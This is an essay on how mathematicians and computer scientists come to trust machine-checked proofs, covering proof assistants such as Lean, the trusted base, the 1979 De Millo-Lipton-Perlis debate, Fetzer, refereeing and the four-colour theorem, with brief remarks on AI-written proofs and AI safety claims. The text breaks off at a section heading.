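# How Communities Come to Trust Machine-Checked Proofs, and Whether AI Safety Claims Can Earn That Trust

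## What a machine-checked proof is and what a person who relies on it must trust

A machine-checked proof, or formal proof, is a mathematical argument written out in full, in a language precise enough for a computer program to verify every step. People, and increasingly AI systems, write these proofs in software called proof assistants. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn built the first, Automath, in the late 1960s. Those in use today include Isabelle, HOL Light, Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. Lean is now the favourite among mathematicians. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Lean's shared library, Mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems in 2.5 million lines of code. Computer scientists use the same tools to prove that programs are correct. Whether such proofs could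 also support claims that an AI system is safe depends on what a checked proof establishes and what it assumes.

An ordinary proof also takes a lot for granted. Its author writes for readers with the same training, skips steps they can supply, and relies on them to object if something doesn't follow. This works well for short arguments but less well for long ones. *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) describes proofs in analytic number theory that run to scores of pages and combine many lemmas. Each lemma holds only for a limited range of its parameters, the ranges have to fit together at the end, and one wrong minus sign can invalidate the whole result. From the nineteenth century on, some proofs were so hard that only specialists could check them, and everyone else took the specialists' word. *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* (Barendregt and Wiedijk, 2005) calls this "sociological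 validation".

A formal proof includes the steps that an ordinary proof skips, so it is longer and takes more work to write. Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated that a formal text is about four times as long as the ordinary one, and that a person needs a working week to formalize one page of an undergraduate textbook. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI has since made formalization much faster. Hales reports that Anthropic's system produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean, in 11 days. Nobody is going to read 13 million lines, so confidence in such a proof has to come from something other than reading it.

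### The square of an odd number

On paper, the proof that the square of an odd number is odd takes one line. An odd number has the form 2k + 1, and its square is 4k² + 4k + 1, which equals 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, again an odd number. De Moura (2026), in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, uses a Lean version of this proof as a demonstration. With a few names changed and the types written out, it reads:

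```
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k : Nat, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem square_is_odd (n : Nat) : IsOdd n → IsOdd (n * n) := by
  intro ⟨k₁, h⟩
  simp [h, IsOdd]
  exists 2 * k₁ * k₁ + 2 * k₁
  lia
```

The first line defines a natural number n (`Nat` means 0, 1, 2 and so on) to be odd if n = 2k + 1 for some k. The next line, up to the `:=`, is the formal statement: if n is odd, then n times n is odd. The `(n : Nat)` after the theorem's name means "for every natural number n".

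Everything after `by` is the proof. It consists of four instructions, which Lean users call tactics, and Lean displays what remains to be proved after each. The `intro` line assumes that n is odd and introduces a number k₁ for which n = 2k₁ + 1. The `simp` line substitutes that equation and unfolds the definition of odd, so it remains to find some k for which (2k₁ + 1)(2k₁ + 1) = 2k + 1. The `exists` line supplies a candidate, 2k₁² + 2k₁. The last line, `lia`, runs an automatic procedure for integer arithmetic, which proves the remaining equation.

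Lean follows these instructions to build a much more detailed object, the proof term. The kernel, the small part of the proof assistant that decides whether to accept a proof, checks this term rather than the instructions. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type, roughly as "whole number" is a type of data, and a proof is an object of that type. The proof term here is a function that takes a number k₁ with evidence that n = 2k₁ + 1 and returns the number 2k₁² + 2k₁ with evidence for the final equation. The kernel works out the function's type from its parts and accepts the theorem if that type matches the one the theorem declares.

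De Moura also gives an example of a failed proof. Someone tries to show that 3 is odd by offering k = 2, which would require 3 = 2 · 2 + 1. Lean rejects this immediately because the tactic evaluates the equation and finds it false. A faulty tactic might have missed the error, but the kernel would still have needed a proof that 3 equals 5, and the rules of the logic provide none. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, ammkrn's guide to writing a checker, therefore classes all tactics as untrusted code, which can be arbitrarily complicated or badly written.

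### Why a small program can judge a large proof

The only step in the example that takes invention is choosing 2k₁² + 2k₁. Somebody had to think of it, but anyone can confirm it by multiplying out. In general, no algorithm can determine, for every mathematical statement, whether a proof of it exists. But an algorithm can always determine whether a given formal text is a proof of a given statement, because the text has finitely many steps and the rules are few. In Barendregt and Wiedijk's terms, provability is undecidable but being a proof is decidable. The checker therefore needs no information about where a proof came from, and it applies the same rules to a proof by a Fields medallist as to one by a language model that tried ten thousand wrong ideas first.

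Checking a proof by machine can still require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the mathematician Kevin Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Buzzard's blog, reports that he needed a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile the code.

The checker is itself a program, so it may have bugs. De Bruijn's answer to this objection was that a checker can be short even when the proof is enormous, because it only has to confirm that each step obeys one of a small number of rules. A logician can then inspect the checker, and anyone who distrusts it can write another and run the same proof through that. Barendregt and Wiedijk say that a proof assistant satisfies the *de Bruijn criterion* if a small independent program can check its proofs. Lean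 meets this criterion by exporting its proof terms to a file that other programs can read. ammkrn judges that writing a checker for such files takes more than an afternoon but is within reach of a capable amateur. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, counts 36 such checkers in a public collection.

A system can keep its trusted part small without storing complete proofs. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, defends a design that Robin Milner devised in the 1970s, when memory was scarce. The system carries out each proof step and then discards it, keeping only the theorem, and the programming language guarantees that only the rules of inference can produce a theorem. Isabelle descends from this design. The drawback, which Paulson concedes, is that a sceptic has to trust the kernel, since there is no stored proof to check with another program. But Paulson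 (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, regards stored proofs as a needless burden and thinks Lean's kernel does too much. Paulson also demands that people be able to read the proof script, because a second computer program will not reassure a mathematician who distrusts computers.

### The trusted base

The trusted base of a verified claim is everything that has to be right, without itself being proved, for the claim to hold. For a theorem in Lean, it starts with the formal statement. The English sentence "the square of an odd number is odd" covers −3, but the Lean theorem concerns only natural numbers. Although the difference is harmless here, the kernel could not have detected it, because the English sentence is not part of its input. The Lean Language Reference's chapter *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and Lean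 can check only whether the proof is valid. De Moura expects AI to write proofs and even draft formal statements, but leaves humans to read each statement and confirm that it is what they meant.

The meaning of a theorem's statement depends on the definitions it uses. If the first line of the example had been typed as `n = 2 * k`, without the `+ 1`, the theorem would still be provable with a slightly different candidate in the `exists` line, and the kernel would accept it. The theorem would still be named `square_is_odd`, but it would be about even numbers. Such a mistake is easy to spot in a one-line definition, but statements in current research can depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Human experts review what goes into Mathlib, and this review is a large part of the library's value.

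A person who relies on a proof must also trust its axioms, the assumptions it starts from. Lean has three standard ones. Roughly, the first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, the second picks a member from any collection known to be non-empty, and the third lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same, such as 1 and 13 on a 12-hour clock. Users can add more axioms, and Lean does not test whether they are true. But it records which axioms each proof uses so that people can audit them, as the *Axioms* chapter of the Lean Language Reference explains. If an author has left a gap in the proof, or in any result it depends on, the record lists an extra axiom.

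The logic that surrounds these axioms could in principle be inconsistent, in which case Lean could prove anything. Logicians have shown that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if ordinary set theory (ZFC, the usual foundation of mathematics) remains consistent when one adds infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", infinities so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) strengthens this result by showing that Lean can prove a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers if and only if that extended set theory can. The Riemann Hypothesis can be formulated as such a statement. A mathematician who accepts the extended set theory therefore has no additional reason to worry about Lean's logic.

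The kernel has to implement that logic correctly. Lean and other proof assistants have had soundness bugs, which are mistakes that let a false proof through. Developers now guard against them with independent checkers, some of which have their own correctness proofs. Anyone relying on the proof must also trust the compiler that built the checker, the operating system and the hardware, and ammkrn's itemized list also includes cosmic rays.

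Of these layers, the statement and its definitions deserve the most worry. All Lean proofs share the same kernel and logic, which thousands of people use every day, and anyone who doubts a result can rerun the proof with a different checker, compiler and machine. But the statement and its definitions are often new with each theorem, and rerunning the proof won't reveal a mistake in them, because every correct checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The strictest procedure in the Lean Language Reference runs several separately written kernels on the same proof, and the reference still lists possible human error in the statement among the remaining assumptions.

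### What "verified" can mean

People use the word "verified" for claims that need quite different support. The most modest claim, that a theorem follows from axioms, needs only a proof and the trusted base just described. Mathematicians also have the advantage of inheriting most of their definitions, which they have argued over for decades.

A more ambitious claim is that a program meets its specification, the formal statement of what the program is supposed to do. Strictly, the proof is about a mathematical model of the program. In *Lean*, a talk at the University of Washington, De Moura (2026) describes an AI system that translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from the programming language C into Lean. The system also proved that if the translated code compresses and then decompresses any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes, at any compression level, it returns the original data.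 This guarantee is strong because no amount of testing could cover every possible file. But the specification does not require the compressed file to be smaller, so two programs that only copied their input would satisfy it. Barendregt and Wiedijk say that much software has no specification because it is hard to decide what a specification should require.

The zlib theorem is also about the Lean translation, so it gives no direct assurance about the C library that other people have installed. The translation itself still has to be turned into a running program. ammkrn points out that trusting a proof about a program requires trusting only the kernel, whereas trusting the running program also requires trusting the Lean compiler (which produces C code), the C compiler, and any hand-written replacements for parts of the code.

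Suppose a company builds a backup service on this library and claims that no customer will ever lose a file. This is a claim about how a real system will behave, and the theorem covers only a small part of it. The rest depends on disks, power supplies, staff and intruders. The proof could be extended to some of these by adding a world model, a mathematical description of the system's surroundings, with a premise such as "two disks in different buildings never fail on the same day". The kernel would accept the premise as a hypothesis and the theorem would be valid, but a flood could still make the premise false. Only measurement, testing and experience can show whether a world model is close enough, and Paulson considers the fit between a formal definition and real-world constraints "inherently imprecise". Paulson complains in particular that computer security researchers have often formalized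 systems in dubious ways that favoured the result they wanted. A claim that an AI system will not cause harm once people are using it is also a claim about how a real system will behave.

### Being justified and being believed

A community can believe a claim that isn't justified, because justification depends on the evidence and arguments for the claim, while belief depends on what the community's members know of that evidence and whom they trust. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour conjecture, that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians accepted the proof for years before anyone found the error in it.

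The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) observes, in describing a "trust bottleneck", that no researcher can verify every result in person, so researchers must accept some results without checking them. Proof assistants change what they have to trust. Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). By his standard, a person does not know that a theorem is true until they have studied it and become convinced. His view seems right about a reader who merely hears that a proof passed, but less clearly right about someone who reads the formal statement, downloads the file and runs a checker of their own choosing. That person still doesn't understand why the theorem is true, but has evidence that does not rest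 on anyone's reputation.

The evidence can also be published before anyone has checked it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers, around 45 per cent of them with Lean code. A month later, according to Xena, nobody had systematically confirmed that the code compiled and that its theorems matched those in the papers. Buzzard had no reason to think these checks would fail.

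## The dispute over whether formal verification gives real confidence

Long before AI wrote any proofs, people argued over whether to believe unread proofs about computer programs. McCarthy (1989), in *The very idea of program verification*, traces proofs about programs to Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who each showed how to prove a small program correct, Turing in 1948. Robert Floyd generalized their method in 1967. The programmer attaches statements to points in the program, describing what must be true whenever the computer reaches them, and proves that each statement follows from the ones before it. By the late 1970s the method had enthusiastic advocates. The designers of the programming language Euclid expected people to verify every program written in it.

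The American computer scientists De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program verification was bound to fail because a formal proof about a program could never give people the kind of confidence that mathematicians have in a theorem.

### How a theorem earns belief

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argue that publishing a proof does little by itself to make a theorem credible. They cite an estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, most of which other mathematicians ignore and some of which turn out to be false. Kempe's faulty proof of the four-color theorem stood for eleven years. They also describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and each badly wanted to find a mistake in the other's, but neither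 could. Opinion shifted only when a third group produced another proof that supported the Americans.

The three authors say mathematicians gain confidence in a proof by discussing, checking and using it. A mathematician explains it to colleagues at a blackboard and reconsiders if they are unimpressed. If they like it, a draft circulates, referees read it, and a wider audience reads it after publication. Readers who believe the result restate it in their own terms, look for other proofs, generalize it and use it. Gauss alone found at least half a dozen proofs of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about the remainders that square numbers leave on division, and by 1979 there were more than fifty. When Paul Cohen used a technique called forcing to prove a theorem in set theory, hardly anyone understood it. Confidence grew as others connected it with more familiar ideas, until graduate students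 were learning it routinely. Only simple and interesting results get this much scrutiny, because mathematicians don't have time for the others.

De Millo and colleagues argue that program verifications get none of the informal scrutiny that mathematicians give theorems. The proof for even a small program can run to dozens of pages of substitutions and simple algebra, which they call "long and involved but shallow". Nobody would sketch one on a napkin or interrupt a friend's work to explain it. They conclude that a person can only believe such a proof blindly or not believe it, so it cannot gain credibility gradually, as a theorem does.

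One answer is to let a computer do the reading. "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" treats fully automatic verifiers as out of the question but imagines one anyway. A programmer feeds in 300 lines of code and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". The programmer now knows that the code matches its specification, but not how dependable it is or what it does outside its intended limits. The paper warns that the message could even do harm, because designers who believe a system cannot fail tend to remove its safeguards, so any failure is massive. It calls this the Titanic effect. Euclid's designers had made no special provision for handling run-time errors, on the grounds that such errors should not occur in verified programs.

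### Changing programs and sprawling specifications

The paper also contains objections that would hold even if people enjoyed reading verifications. Commercial software changes daily or hourly, and altering one line can wreck a program in ways nobody predicted. The authors saw no reason to think that a proof for one version would carry over to the next, or that small proofs about a system's parts would combine into a proof about the whole.

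Specifications were a further difficulty. An important theorem usually has a short statement, but the payroll of the French national railway involved more than 3,000 pay rates, and the specification of an operating system could fill volumes without anyone believing it complete. Even when a specification is short, a person has to translate informal requirements into formal terms, and no proof covers that step. Comparing a program with its specification is also informative only if people derived the two independently. In practice, when a program fails, programmers consult the specification to repair it, or revise the specification in response to the failure.

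De Millo and colleagues wanted programmers to aim for reliability, as engineers do. Engineers reuse designs that have worked and submit them to their peers, rather than deducing by logic that a bridge will stand, and they accept that nothing they build will be perfect.

### The replies of the time

Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of proving programs correct, had already attacked a version of the paper presented at a conference in 1977. In *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*, he wrote that it caricatured verification, for example by suggesting that each line of program needs 66 lines of proof. He replied that researchers did exchange proofs about programs and that the good ones were concise. In his view, the paper made verifications unfit for discussion simply by describing them as long, ugly and boring.

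Communications of the ACM, which published the 1979 paper, printed eleven letters about it that November under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Most of the letter writers were delighted with the paper, and one thanked the authors for explaining why a business manager need not look for proofs of correctness. Two, Leslie Lamport and W. D. Maurer, opposed it outright.

Lamport compared programmers who only test their programs to geometers before Euclid, who could check a theorem only by drawing diagrams. Floyd and others had since shown that a program is a mathematical object that people can reason about. Lamport denied that a "general election" could settle whether a theorem is correct, and considered a program only a conjecture until someone demonstrates its correctness. The journal's rules for publishing algorithms covered indentation and comments but did not require any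 argument that an algorithm worked. Lamport asked only that authors convince readers that their algorithms work, by the "frail, human standards of mathematicians". In a later note on the *Letter to the Editor* (1979), Lamport explains that the letter was a plea to change those rules and that the journal printed it as a rebuttal. Lamport credits the 1979 paper with excellent observations, but objects that it compared a sensible form of engineering with the most naive form of verification. Lamport's letter therefore defends arguing for a program's correctness but leaves open whether a machine should check the argument.

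Maurer defended machine checking point by point. The three authors had quoted an estimate that a formal proof of one of Ramanujan's conjectures, starting from set theory and elementary analysis, would take two thousand pages. Maurer replied that formal proofs can use known theorems, as ordinary proofs do, so they would be ten or perhaps a hundred times longer than ordinary proofs, not inconceivably long. Barendregt and Wiedijk later estimated a factor of four. Maurer also compared proofs that nobody reads to the machine code that a compiler produces. Programmers never read that code but trust the compiler, and he hoped they would come to trust verifiers in the same way.

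Maurer thought the objection that programs keep changing confused careless changes with reasoned ones. If a programmer revises one subroutine and keeps to its specification, the proofs about the others still hold. A main program with n subroutines needs n + 1 proofs, which together cover the whole program. Maurer also denied that verifications were too dull to share. While driving home from a visit to a colleague, Maurer had realized how to prove that an 11-line sorting program always stops, and rushed back to explain.

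The authors replied that this story supported their case, because the sorting program was short and interesting. They doubted that Maurer would think about a report generator in accounting software while driving. They also noted that nobody had objective evidence that verification found errors as effectively as casual testing. This was a fair challenge in 1979. Maurer himself estimated that proving a two-page program that prints cheques would cost about $10,000.

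Nobody disputed that the step from what people want to a specification is informal. Maurer agreed that there are "two kinds of software correctness, only one of which can be proved", and gave the example of a verified program that sends out a cheque for $0.00 because its specification did not rule that out. Richard Hill, who had ten years' experience with statistical software, wrote that ordinary bugs are usually easy to fix, while a wrong specification may mean rewriting the system. Joshua Turner, who worked for an insurance company, pointed out that a machine-readable specification is itself a kind of program and just as prone to error. Turner concluded that a verifier can only show that two encodings of a specification agree. This would still be useful if different people had written them, since a mistake would go undetected only if both had made it.

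### Fetzer and the physical machine

Nine years later, the philosopher James Fetzer questioned whether even a flawless proof could establish what a computer will do. In *Program verification* (1988), he argued that the term "program verification" is ambiguous. It can refer to an algorithm, which is a logical structure that people can prove things about, or to a program running on a machine, which is part of a physical process whose behavior people can learn only from experience. Even if a proof established that a program returns 4 for 2 + 2, a computer with a faulty memory chip could still return 5.

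Fetzer's main target was Tony Hoare, a founder of the field. Hoare had written that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text. A 1986 newsgroup post, *Mathematical checking of programs (quoting Tony Hoare)*, also quotes him calling proof "technically, a completely reliable method" of ensuring correctness, though he qualified the claim later in the same sentence.

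Ten researchers called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter to Communications of the ACM, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They denied that their field promised absolute guarantees about hardware, and complained that Fetzer had ignored its work on compilers, operating systems and chips. In reply, Fetzer distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but applies only to abstract objects, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but is never conclusive. The researchers' compilers and chips were physical things, so only relative verification could apply to them. The journal's editor revealed that four well-known computer scientists had reviewed the article and that it had gone through four rounds of revision.

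In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise surveyed the calmer replies to Fetzer. Three verification researchers, Bevier, Smith and Young, considered the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical description too small to matter. They said that denying that mathematics can usefully model a gate would mean denying that physical science is possible. John Dobson and Brian Randell faulted both sides, arguing that verification researchers had oversold their work and that Fetzer had confused the reasons why a program behaves correctly with the evidence for believing that it will.

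Barwise answered that every use of mathematics has the gap Fetzer described. A theorem about a model applies to the world only as far as the model fits it, and usually no one can prove that it fits. Barwise called the mistake of treating a model as the thing itself the Fallacy of Identification. But engineers build computers and understand them well, so mathematical models of computers fit better than most. A proof about such a model can support a well-justified belief, though not certainty.

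This answer seems right, and Fetzer's view was close to it. In an angry online exchange, Fetzer later insisted that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics. But Barwise was optimistic because engineers design computers to behave like the logic. That reason doesn't apply to hospital patients or other drivers, whom nobody designed to match a mathematical model.

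### Different standards of proof

The two sides also meant different things by "proof". In *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), a study of the first decades of mechanized proof, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that standards of proof differ between communities. Mathematicians generally accept an argument that convinces trained readers, while logicians and many computer scientists reserve the word for a sequence of steps in a formal system, each of which a machine could check.

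De Millo and colleagues advised verifiers to stop calling their verifications proofs. In Barwise's summary, Fetzer held nearly the opposite view, that mathematicians mostly publish "proof sketches" and the social process determines which of them really are sketches of a formal proof. Even the builders of proof assistants disagree, for instance over Paulson's demand for a readable script. A proof that meets one community's standard may therefore fail to convince another, even if neither has made a mistake.

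### The prediction that nobody would scrutinize formal proofs

The 1979 paper contains a forecast, a claim about what justifies belief and a claim about specifications, and these have not held up equally well. It forecast that verification of real systems would never succeed and that no community would form around it: "The message will never read 'VERIFIED'". By 2009 this was plainly wrong. In *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) cited formal proofs about compilers, hardware and parts of operating systems, and formal proofs in mathematics of 30,000 to 75,000 lines. They added that large programs are also long formal texts and work most of the time. People had evidently found ways to manage formal detail on that scale, and the same methods might work for proofs.

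A community did form around formal proofs, contrary to what De Millo, Lipton and Perlis expected in 1979. They thought nobody would study another person's verification, because no verification has any necessary connection with another. Shared libraries created that connection. A lemma that one person proves in Lean or Isabelle can be reused in other people's proofs, so they have a reason to read it and improve it. Asperti and colleagues regard the development of formal proofs as a social process for this reason, and think proof assistants should make collaboration easier. *Is truth futureproof?* (Martens, Tosch and colleagues, 2026) describes some of the community's institutions. Reviewers at the main programming languages conferences can run the formal proof behind a paper, and Isabelle's users maintain a peer-reviewed archive. In these settings, people mostly read definitions, theorem statements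 and useful lemmas. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that hardly anyone reads a long formal proof from beginning to end.

They were also right for a long time about ordinary programming, where verification remained rare. In 1996 Hoare asked how software had become so reliable without proof, and wrote that the problem of program correctness had turned out to be "far less serious than predicted" (quoted by Regehr on a computer science blog). In 2010 Moshe Vardi, editor in chief of Communications of the ACM, judged that the 1979 paper looked misguided, and Lipton and De Millo objected (Perlis had died in 1990), as Donaldson (2010) reports. They still held their view in 2021, when they took part in an event billed as a debate on whether their points had survived. Computational Complexity's *I went to the "debate" about Program Verif and the Lipton-Demillo-Perlis paper* (2021) notes that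 it wasn't really a debate, because the moderator agreed with them too.

Their worry about change has returned in a form they did not anticipate, because a formal proof is software and can stop working when the proof assistant or a library changes, even if the theorem stays the same. Martens and colleagues found that several proofs from five to ten years ago no longer run as they stand. A 2005 project invited researchers to solve benchmark problems in different proof assistants, and some of the links to its solutions are now dead. Conference reviewers run a proof only once, around the time of publication. A proof that no longer runs may still be correct, and someone who can reconstruct the old software can still check it. But public re-checking depends on people maintaining the files, and Martens and colleagues found little published work that repeats old checks.

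### Whether a proof must be read to justify belief

De Millo and colleagues also claimed that verifications are worthless unless people can read, understand and refine them. But reading a proof serves more than one purpose. Asperti and colleagues, drawing on a 2005 article in *Science*, separate certifying that a theorem is true from explaining why it is true. Martens and colleagues make a similar distinction between convincing and explaining, and observe that it affects how people write. A writer who only wants to convince can leave most of the proof to automatic tactics, but one who wants to explain has to choose definitions and steps that a reader can follow.

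The 1979 view fails as a claim about certifying proofs. Reading helps certify a proof because readers notice mistakes, but in the paper's own examples they noticed them late or not at all. The rival topologists could not find the error even when they knew that one of the two proofs had to contain one. A sound kernel rejects any invalid step, however long and dull the proof. Some of the evidence about programs that the paper described as missing now exists too. A reader of Lipton's blog described tests that compared C compilers on randomly generated programs and found errors in every compiler, but none in the verified part of one called CompCert.

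People still rely on a social process, but they now apply it mainly to the checker. Another letter-writer of 1979, Harvey Abramson, asked who would verify the verifier. Part of the answer is that Lean's many users and rival checkers test its kernel, much as readers test a theorem. Unlike scrutiny of a single theorem, this testing supports every proof the kernel checks.

Over the years, Lipton has put more weight on a different matter, whether a proof explains its theorem. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach?*, admits to mixed feelings about the paper but stands by the point that a proof must show why something is true. The post contrasts two results on sphere packing. Thomas Hales needed a formal proof to remove doubts about the three-dimensional case. Maryna Viazovska's proof for eight dimensions was so clear that a number of people understood it within days, and within a week Viazovska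 and four colleagues had extended it to 24 dimensions. Mathematicians have good reason to prefer the second kind of proof. But this argument is about what proofs are for, and it does not show that a theorem is in doubt if nobody has read its proof. Someone who relies on a verified compiler needs it to be correct but does not need to understand why it is.

### The claim about specifications

The claim about specifications has held up best. Maurer conceded it in 1979, Asperti and colleagues repeat Maurer's answer that correctness has a formal and an informal part, and Lipton still asks who proves that the specification is correct. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, explain why better software cannot remove the problem. Suppose somebody wants a machine to check that a formal statement S expresses an informal question Q. The machine can compare only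 formal objects, so it needs a formal version of Q, called S′. Somebody then has to establish that S′ expresses Q, which is the same problem again, so at some point a person has to judge that a formal text means what people intend.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that machine checking has made this judgement scarcer relative to the need for it. A mathematician who checks a proof by hand has to understand the objects involved, and so tends to notice if the theorem is about the wrong ones. When a kernel checks the proof, nobody catches this mistake as a by-product of the checking. Meanwhile, AI can produce certified results at a rate that doesn't depend on how many people can judge them.

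They illustrate this with two releases by OpenAI. In May 2026 one of its models disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. On the same day, five mathematicians published a shorter version of the proof, which they had verified themselves. In August the company released ten further results with complete Lean proofs. People needed to read only the files containing the formal statements, which came to 55.6 kilobytes, compared with 20.6 megabytes for the proofs. But those files introduced 218 definitions of their own, many for notions that Lean's users had already defined and reviewed in Mathlib. The project's records listed its review status as "agent-reviewed". Four weeks later, mathematicians were still disputing one of the ten results, a counterexample to a conjecture of Alain Connes. Its statement is 223 lines long,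 and Kallel and El Louadi found no qualified specialist who had publicly said what those lines mean.

Two releases from one company are weak evidence for a general law, as Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge. Their regress argument shows only that some human judgement has to remain, not how much time it must take. As they point out, statements that used Mathlib's definitions wherever possible would need less judgement. They go too far in saying the 1979 paper was right that "unread proofs confer no belief". An unread proof that passes a sound checker is still a very good reason to believe the formal statement, whatever that statement means.

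De Millo and colleagues were wrong to treat this limit as a reason to give up on verification. Maurer's programmer can add a line to the specification that forbids cheques for $0.00, prove the program correct again, and never see that error again. But somebody has to notice the cheque first, because the original proof was valid and gave no sign that the specification lacked a requirement.

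## How mathematicians came to accept proof assistants

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought that theorems deserve belief because mathematicians scrutinize one another's work. Journals organize part of this scrutiny through refereeing, in which an expert reports on a paper before the journal decides whether to publish it. Referees check less than outsiders tend to assume, and some proofs have been too long, or too dependent on computers, for anyone to referee properly.

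### What referees check and miss

*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) draws on 95 interviews, 87 of them with journal editors, and on 100 technical reports by referees. Editors usually ask only one referee to check a proof, because the work is slow. Interviewees said it took them eight to ten hours on average, and sometimes 50. Hardly anyone reads the whole proof line by line. Referees look for the outline of the argument, decide where it is most likely to fail, and study those places closely. One interviewee who had worked on a well-known problem would open a 70-page paper about it at page 37, where they knew the difficulty had to come. Another, impressed by the first part of a 34-page paper, "simply believed" the second. Referees also check papers less closely when the authors have a good record. One editor said the process would break down if every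 paper got the same scrutiny.

Referees rarely find a plain mistake. More often they reach a step they cannot follow, and cannot tell whether the author left something out or they missed something obvious. Usually the author can supply the detail. Nick Katz, who refereed Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, emailed Wiles many questions that he answered easily, and then one that he could not. The question exposed a flaw that Katz had missed when he heard Wiles lecture on the proof, and that took a year to repair. Other doubts never become a definite objection. One editor could not get anyone to comment on a paper, and learned at a party that specialists distrusted the result but had not found a mistake.

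The interviewees didn't regard publication as a guarantee. One said that peer review "adds a bit of certainty". Serious mistakes tend to surface later, when someone, often the author, tries to use the result. The delay matters because papers build on other papers. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* (Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, 2010) points out that anyone who cites a theorem without checking it relies on the paper's referee, on the referees of the papers it cites, and so on. It quotes Hales, who wondered how to become confident enough to cite a fundamental theorem whose proof fills 1,728 pages. He thought he would be lucky to work through it in a year.

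Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002, found that errors in his own work had passed through this system. In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), an article for the newsletter of the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) in Princeton, he describes a paper he wrote there in 1992–93. Several groups of mathematicians studied it in seminars and used it in their research. In 1999–2000, Voevodsky lectured on the material while a colleague, Pierre Deligne, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that a key lemma was false. A weaker lemma was enough for all the applications, and he published the correction in 2006. He thought the error had gone unnoticed because mathematicians hardly ever check a difficult technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it looks like arguments they know to be correct.

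The other error lasted longer. In 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample to the main theorem of a paper that Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov had written in 1989. Simpson could not say where their proof went wrong, so it was unclear who had made the mistake. Voevodsky believed until the autumn of 2013 that he and Kapranov were right. Other researchers stopped using the theorem, but nobody challenged him or Kapranov. Voevodsky thought this was partly because Simpson could not locate the error and partly because mathematicians relied on reputation, and he and Kapranov were both well regarded by then.

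Nautilus reports only two errors in Voevodsky's roughly 60 papers. He was frightened because the work he wanted to do next was harder to check than either of the two papers with errors.

### The four-colour theorem

Computers entered the argument through the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions with a common border match. Kempe's 1879 proof was faulty, but its plan was sound. He supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with the fewest regions. Such a map must contain a region with at most five neighbours. Erasing part of that region's border leaves a map with fewer regions, so four colours are enough for it. Kempe then restored the border and rearranged the colours until one was free for the region. If this always worked, no map could need five colours, but his way of rearranging the colours can fail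 when the region has five neighbours.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed the plan by looking at clusters of regions instead of single regions. They drew up a list of clusters and proved that a smallest map needing five colours must contain at least one of them but cannot contain any, so no such map exists. But the proof required a computer to work through a billion cases. People had also checked some 10,000 cases by hand, and readers found several small errors in the hand-checked cases.

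Some mathematicians disliked the proof because it did not explain why the theorem was true. In *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, Gonthier considers another complaint more rational: programmers make mistakes, and it is hard to relate a program precisely to the theorem it is meant to help prove. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that accepting the proof would bring an empirical element into mathematics, since belief in the theorem would depend partly on what a machine had done. In the 1990s Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas cut the list to 633 clusters and had computers check both parts. This removed most of the remaining doubt, but people still had to trust the special-purpose programs.

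Georges Gonthier's 2005 formal proof, written in Coq, covers both the mathematics and the programs. Coq checked that the case-checking programs do what the proof needs. To confirm that the final statement is the four-colour theorem, a person has to read about 30 lines that define maps and colourings and about 200 that define the real numbers. The other 60,000 or so lines don't need a human referee.

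Gonthier's proof still has the empirical element that worried Tymoczko, because it depends on a processor, an operating system, a compiler and Coq. The older kind of checking was empirical too, since it depended on whether human readers noticed a mistake. But the tools Gonthier relied on are general ones that people test constantly on other work, so a doubter has to question those tools rather than a program that Appel and Haken wrote for a single purpose.

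### The Kepler conjecture and the odd-order theorem

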